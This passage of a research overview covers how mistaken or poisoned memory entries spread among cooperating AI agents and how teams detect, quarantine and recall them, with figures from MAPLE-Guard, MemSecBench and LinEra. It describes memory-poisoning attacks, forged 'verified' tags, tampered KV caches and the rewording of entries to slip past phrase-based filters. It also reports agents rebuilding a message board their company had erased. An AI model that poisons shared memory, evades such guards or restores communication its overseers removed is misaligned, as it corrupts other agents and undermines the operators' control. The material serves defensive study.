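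Checks also delay useful warnings. If the payment company really has changed its system, other agents need to know before a slow check finishes. In the meantime, the writer can keep using its own entry, and the system can share urgent claims labeled "unchecked" and without any instructions. B would then have read that the payment test had failed once, with no advice to skip it. The Arcade.dev result suggests that some readers would still treat such a claim as settled.

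A more serious objection is that an attacker can forge a tag. Karamchandani and colleagues labelled their forged records as the agent's own work and as "verified", and a simple source check accepted them. Their own filter stopped all the forgeries on the hospital agent, but it relied partly on phrases typical of the attack, and it gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew how it worked and reworded the entries.

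The best response is to stop writers from filling in their own tags. MemClaw replaces any agent name that a client supplies with the one linked to the client's login key. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to sign sensitive entries when they write them and verify the signature each time they read them. It also recommends restricting each agent to the parts of memory it needs. These measures prevent impersonation and secret changes, but an agent that has adopted a mistaken belief will still sign it with a valid key.

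### Content that text checks cannot see

Some agents pass each other their KV cache directly, as well as text. The cache holds numbers that a model stores for each token as it reads. In a question-answering experiment, several specialist agents each read part of the evidence and sent a coordinator a short message together with their cache. With the model Qwen3-4B, the coordinator answered 33.8% of questions exactly right, compared with 23.1% when the specialists sent only text.

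The researchers then altered the cache and left the message unchanged. Performance could collapse even though the message still looked plausible, and a checker that read only the text did not detect the change. Checks for numbers of unusual size caught some crude changes, but an attacker could adapt to evade these checks. A signature that tied the cache to its sender, session and message worked much better, accepting all 774 legitimate transfers and rejecting all 295 altered ones.

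The signature shows that nobody changed the cache on the way. If a specialist adopted a false belief before computing the cache, the signature will still be valid, and the coordinator will receive the belief in a form that no person can read. A tag naming the sender would at least let an operator find everything a suspect agent has passed on, as it would with the owl-loving teacher model's lists of numbers. To check the content, the operator would have to test how the receiving agent behaves with and without the cache, much as Chen and colleagues do with written lessons.

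## Tests of quarantine, recall and repair

Checks before sharing let some wrong entries through. When a team later suspects one, it can quarantine the entry and then look for everything that came from it. Several studies from 2026 test parts of this process, though mostly on a single agent's memory.

### What a team can isolate

In the online shop, the operator could hide agent A's line from the notes file. The team would lose only that line, and new readers would not adopt the mistake from it, but hiding it would not correct agent B, which has already read it. The operator could also remove B's permission to write to the file, so that B could finish its work on refunds without adding more lines. Isolating B completely would also stop its messages and code changes, and the team would lose B's work.

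An operator who can't tell which entries are wrong may have to switch off the whole store. In the GAIA test of shared lessons, the agents would have solved only twelve fewer of the 301 tasks without it. A team that keeps its only record of a project in the store would lose far more.

### Holding every new entry

A team can also hold every new entry for a time, whether or not anyone suspects it. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Self-Evolution Backfires* on a library of skills, short written lessons that an agent drew from its own work on command-line tasks. New skills started in a "Cold" tier, where the agent could not see them. A skill moved up to "Warm" if it had the right format, did not lower the success rate on 14 held-out tasks and passed a language model's review. It became "Hot", and visible to the agent, only if it improved results when combined with the other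 Hot skills.

An agent that admitted every skill solved 48% of its tasks in the first round and 62% in the third, but only 50% in the fifth, when it had 179 skills. With the tiers, the success rate rose every round and reached 72% with 37 skills. The agent had drawn its skills from these same 50 tasks, so the figures are inflated, and their margins of error are about 15 percentage points.

The tiers also held back useful skills. In the second round, the agent that admitted everything led by 60% to 58%. On a second benchmark of single commands, the library of 179 skills scored 65.5%, compared with 69.0% for the selected 37 and 57.5% for three hand-written skills. Much of what the tiers kept out was therefore harmless or helpful on easier tasks.

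### How MAPLE-Guard decides

Xiong and colleagues' MAPLE-Guard applies quarantine to a team of agents with private and shared memory stores. Whenever an agent writes, retrieves, promotes, reuses or updates an entry, the system records a memory link with the source, destination, entry, action and round. Together, these links trace the entry's path between agents.

Each entry has a scope (private, shared or blocked) and a state (active, retrievable, promotable or quarantined). It also has trust and hazard scores from 0 to 1, and a risk score, r, which is a weighted sum of eight signals. The entry's source counts for 24% and its record of handovers for 20%. Four signals detect set phrases: claims of success such as "validated" (14%), instructions (14%), text that favours a particular answer option (12%) and trigger phrases (10%). The last two are whether most retrieved entries give the same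 answer (4%) and how little the agent that wrote the entry is trusted (2%). The main rules are as follows.

| Step | Condition | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write | Text mentions passwords or similar secrets | Reject |
| Write | r is at least 0.50 and the source or handovers look suspicious | Quarantine |
| Write | Suspicious source, with a claim of success or a favoured answer | Quarantine |
| Write | Hazard is at least 0.65 and trust at most 0.35 | Quarantine |
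| Write | Text contains an instruction | Store with a notice that it is unverified |
| Retrieve | r is at least 0.48 | Keep out of the prompt |
| Promote to the shared store | r is at least 0.34, trust is below 0.62, or the source is external | Quarantine |
| Reuse by another agent | Entry is inactive or outside its scope | Block |

Quarantine keeps the text but makes it inactive. The payment note would probably avoid quarantine. It contains none of the set phrases, so its r would be roughly 0.1. Agent A also finished its task, and in one of the test set-ups, a memory from a successful task starts with a trust of 0.78, which is enough for promotion.

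### What MAPLE-Guard achieved

The tests used teams of eight agents, three of them under an attacker's control, on 200 tasks with three rounds of communication. Each of the five types of task came with a different attack. MINJA uses ordinary queries to get an agent to write a malicious record, MemoryGraft plants fake accounts of past success, and AgentPoison plants entries that an agent retrieves when it encounters a trigger phrase. Of the other two attacks, one injects instructions into prompts and the other steers agents towards a risky tool.

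Xiong and colleagues counted an answer as damaged if an honest agent retrieved poisoned memory and then failed the task. They counted a task as solved if enough honest agents, usually at least half, got it right. The table shows the results without a defence and with MAPLE-Guard, averaged over three network shapes.

| Tasks and attack | Damaged answers, Qwen3.5-122B | Damaged answers, Gemma 4 31B | Tasks solved, Qwen | Tasks solved, Gemma |
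| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge, MINJA | 51% → 0.3% | 75% → 6% | 47% → 90% | 22% → 56% |
| Long user histories, MemoryGraft | 38% → 0.9% | 68% → 0.7% | 54% → 74% | 38% → 42% |
| Actions in apps, AgentPoison | 35% → 0.2% | 69% → 0% | 43% → 99.8% | 24% → 95% |
| Common sense, injected prompts | 38% → 24% | 29% → 22% | 68% → 80% | 75% → 79% |
| Tool use, tool attack | 21% → 5% | 84% → 56% | 80% → 98% | 15% → 33% |

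Some of the lower success rates reflect Gemma's own limits. Without an attack, it solved about 57% of the general-knowledge tasks and 34% of the tasks on long user histories, although those tests used random networks. With MAPLE-Guard, it did about as well or better under attack.

The guard did little harm to ordinary work. Without an attack, it lowered the share of tasks solved in three of the ten combinations of model and task, by at most 1.5 percentage points. The largest gain was 7.0 points.

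These results have three limitations. First, the guard raises or lowers trust by checking the team's answers against the benchmark's answer key, which few working teams would have. When the researchers withheld this feedback in a separate test on app actions with Gemma, damaged answers rose from 0.1% to 16.3% and tasks solved fell from 88% to 68%. Second, the attackers did not know about the guard. If they had, they could probably have reworded their entries to avoid its set phrases. Third, the guard hardly helped larger teams. It reduced damaged answers from 26.5% to 23.2% with 30 agents and from 24.3% to 21.8% with 50. These teams also had more attackers, so size alone may not be the cause.

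### Cutting links between agents

Earlier defences mostly monitored messages. G-Safeguard, from 2025, treats a team as a graph of who talks to whom and intervenes on connections that seem to carry an attack. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, an adapted version reduced the share of damaged answers on app actions from 35% to 23% with Qwen, but did not reduce it with Gemma. Cutting a link between two agents cannot stop one from reading what the other has already left in a shared store. The comparison gives MAPLE-Guard an advantage because the older systems lacked access to the data attached to each entry.

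PIGuard, a classifier that screens text at retrieval for injected instructions, was a stronger alternative than the earlier ones. It matched MAPLE-Guard on app actions with Qwen and did better on tool use with Gemma, where 32% of answers were damaged, compared with 56% for MAPLE-Guard. Adding MAPLE-Guard to PIGuard raised the share of user-history tasks that Gemma solved from 55% to 70%.

The guard's effect also depended on where it intervened. On app actions with Gemma, a version of MAPLE-Guard that acted only at retrieval left 21.6% of answers damaged, compared with 0.1% for the full system. In a test on user histories, removing the check on promotion to the shared store did more harm than removing any other check, raising the share of damaged answers from 0.9% to 14.5%. An operator with limited time should therefore start with that check.

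### Recalling a note and its copies

Quarantining an entry leaves its copies in place. Suppose agent B repeats A's payment note in the notes file, and agent C copies the note into its private memory. Overnight, a consolidation step merges B's entry with two sound ones, "the payment test needs a network connection" and "refund tests take ten minutes". If each entry has a tag listing the entries it came from, the operator can start from A's note and follow the links forward.

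| Item | Came from | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's note | One failed run | Withdraw it and write an accurate note from the log |
| B's line | A's note and B's own work | Withdraw "known to be broken", but keep the record that B skipped the test |
| C's private copy | A's note | Withdraw it |
| The summary | B's line and two sound entries | Withdraw it and rebuild it from the sound entries |
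| The refund change | B's work without the test | Run the payment test on it |
| The automatic checks | C's decision to remove the test | Put the test back |

The last two items are outside memory, so the operator can find them only if the system also records which entries an agent had read when it acted.

If B's tag does not name A's note as a parent, the search finds only C's copy. It misses B's line and everything derived from it, including the summary, so all of that stays in use.

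Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, tested two ways of recording a memory entry's parents. Their system, LinEra, erases personal data from an agent's memory without having to search for copies but, like a recall, it reaches only the copies whose parents it recorded. It lists as parents everything the model saw when it wrote an entry. They compared this with a rule that lists only the three most similar texts. Using a seven-billion-parameter model that summarised whole sessions, they planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, and then deleted the messages that contained them. Surviving memories still mentioned the subject of 13 of the secrets under the similarity rule, and of none under LinEra's rule.

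The complete rule also withdraws many sound memories, because it removes every entry whose author saw the deleted text, whether or not the author used it. If a team deletes a random share p of its sources, a memory based on f of them survives with probability (1 − p)^f. For p = 1%, that is 96% when f is 4 and 16% when f is 180. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of the memories the model had written from whole sessions, which drew on 182 messages on average, but only 3.8% of those written from four messages at a time. A later recall therefore removes far fewer sound memories if entries are short and draw on few sources.

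A team can recover most of this loss by having the model rewrite the withdrawn memories from the surviving sources. In the same test, a score for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the deletion and returned to 27.9 after the rewriting. LinEra's encryption makes everything derived from a deleted source permanently unreadable, which suits privacy requests. A team recalling a note it believes is false would do better to quarantine the copies, in case the note turns out to be right.

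### Removing the source alone

Shang and colleagues measured how much performance recovers if an operator removes only the original harmful entries. In the library that had grown to 179 skills, performance had fallen 12.3 points from its peak. Removing the eight original harmful skills recovered 1.7 of those points. Removing those eight and every skill derived from them recovered 6.7 points, but required records that most skill libraries do not keep. Each figure comes from 150 runs, so 1.7 points is fewer than three extra successes.

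The conclusion that contamination is irreversible goes too far. An operator who had saved the library from the third round could restore it and get back to 62%, but would lose the 74 skills added since. A saved copy is most useful when the operator knows roughly when the contamination began and little of value has been added since. Recall by lineage keeps later work but depends on complete tags.

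### Can agents repair their own memory?

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can clean its own memory. They ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. In each case, the agent first met malicious content during an ordinary task. If the agent stored it, the researchers made two copies of the poisoned memory. With one copy, they gave the agent a task that the content could influence. With the other, they asked the agent to compare its memory with the authoritative documents in its workspace, remove or correct only what was unsafe, and keep the rest.

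On average, agents stored the malicious content in 84.2% of cases, and it led to the harmful result in 50.3%. When asked to repair a poisoned memory, they removed the bad content 86.3% of the time but kept all the required good memories only 62.5% of the time. They did both in 56.1% of cases, under a strict standard that counted losing a single required memory as a failure.

The result depended heavily on the software around the model. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 managed both.

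| Memory system | With OpenClaw | With Hermes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in files | 88% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 86% | 62% |
| Mem0 with linked entities | 87% | 35% |
| A-MEM | 93% | 24% |

A-MEM was the best choice with OpenClaw and the worst with Hermes, so an operator can't judge how well a memory system recovers without testing it in their own setup.

After the repair, Chen and colleagues judged only the contents of memory and did not give the agent another task. MemSecBench therefore shows how often the bad content was gone, but not whether the agent then behaved normally. The benchmark also gives each agent a document that contradicts the bad content, whereas the shop's agents would have to look for such evidence in the test logs.

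### Why a deleted note comes back

After the operator deletes A's note from the file, B's running session still contains it. If B then writes a summary of its work, the claim returns under a new date and author. Even cleaning B's memory may not change what B does that day. According to Chen and colleagues, Hermes copies its built-in memory into the prompt when a session starts, so a deletion takes effect only in the next session.

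Restarting B first does not help either, because the new session will load the note again. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested a similar case by clearing agents' sessions between tasks but keeping their skill libraries, and reported that harm carried over into the new session in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method. A safer order is to stop all writing to the store, withdraw the note and its copies, restart every agent that read them, and only then allow writing again.

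Copies also survive in places the operator may not think to search, such as private memories, documents and standing instructions. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of mem0, a popular memory system, writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. Agents probably don't search that table during ordinary work, but a backup would include it. Lin and colleagues propose that whenever a team restores an old copy of its memory, the system should reapply every deletion made after that copy was saved. They also cite a repair method that traced which actions depended on a faulty memory and redid only those. It improved immediate recovery, but some faults still recurred.

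A mistake can also return after every copy has been deleted. If the connection drops again, another agent may draw the same conclusion as A. OpenAI's agents similarly built a new message board after the company had erased the old one. The operator should therefore replace the note with a correction, such as "payment test works, earlier failure was a dropped connection". A correction can also reach agents that still hold the belief. In one experiment, agents that had been warned persuaded carriers to clean up their own files.

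### Quick detection or wide immunity

In the earlier example with an R of 3, two thirds of the agents had to be immune to stop the spread. Quick detection can stop it too. Suppose that the carrier writes its ten entries at a rate of one a day, and that after T days the operator stops it and withdraws everything it wrote. If the three reads of each entry are spread evenly over 20 days, then for T up to 10

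R = T × 0.15 × T/2 × 0.1 = 0.0075T²

where T is the number of entries so far, 0.15 the reads per entry per day, T/2 the average age of an entry and 0.1 the chance of adoption. Halving the delay cuts R to a quarter, because the carrier writes fewer entries and agents have less time to read each one.

| Days until withdrawal | R if reads are spread over 20 days | R if agents read each entry at once |
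| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 3 |

In this example, a weekly review would be enough for a database that agents seldom search, but the operator has only about three days for a file that many agents read within hours. Making half the agents immune halves every figure in the table, which would extend those three days to more than six.

The operator must also find most of the carriers. If the operator stops two thirds of them instantly but never finds the rest, the rest keep R at 1. Instantly detecting a given share of carriers lowers R as much as making that share of agents immune. Immunity protects agents from the first exposure, but usually only against a type of content that someone has foreseen, so quick detection is more realistic for an unforeseen mistake such as the payment note.

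When a few entries cause most exposures, the operator should first quarantine the ones that agents are likely to read most in the coming days. Suppose a team has 100 suspect entries. Five load in every session and get 40 reads a week each, while the other 95 get one. The five account for 200 of the 295 weekly exposures. If all the entries are equally convincing, quarantining those five lowers R from 3 to 0.97 and leaves time to examine the rest.

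### What quarantine costs

Mistakenly quarantining an entry does the most harm when the entry is widely read, because so many agents rely on it. Hiding a single line is therefore much better than hiding the whole file. Lin and colleagues describe a similar problem at retrieval. In one study, stronger penalties for untrusted sources could restore accuracy but also excluded legitimate evidence.

A guard that scores entries by task results may also penalise useful warnings. MAPLE-Guard adds 0.03 to an entry's trust when the team succeeds and subtracts 0.05 when it fails. By that rule alone, an entry loses trust on average if fewer than 62.5% of the tasks that use it succeed. Agents are likely to retrieve a correct warning about a difficult job when they are already likely to fail. Four failures in a row would lower the warning's trust from 0.78 to 0.58, too low for promotion to the shared store.

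Quarantine is especially risky for a correct minority view. A guard that removes the entry that disagrees with the rest, as A-MemGuard does, would hide agent D's correct report that the payment test had passed. Other agents could then neither check the report nor add evidence for it, so it might never leave quarantine. MAPLE-Guard avoids this error because it treats an answer shared by most entries as slightly more suspicious, but this adds at most 0.02 to the risk score.

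When reports conflict, a team can quarantine the advice and leave the reports visible. In the shop, that would mean hiding "skip it" while showing that the test failed for A and passed for D. Agents would then run the test, and would lose only a minute if A was right.
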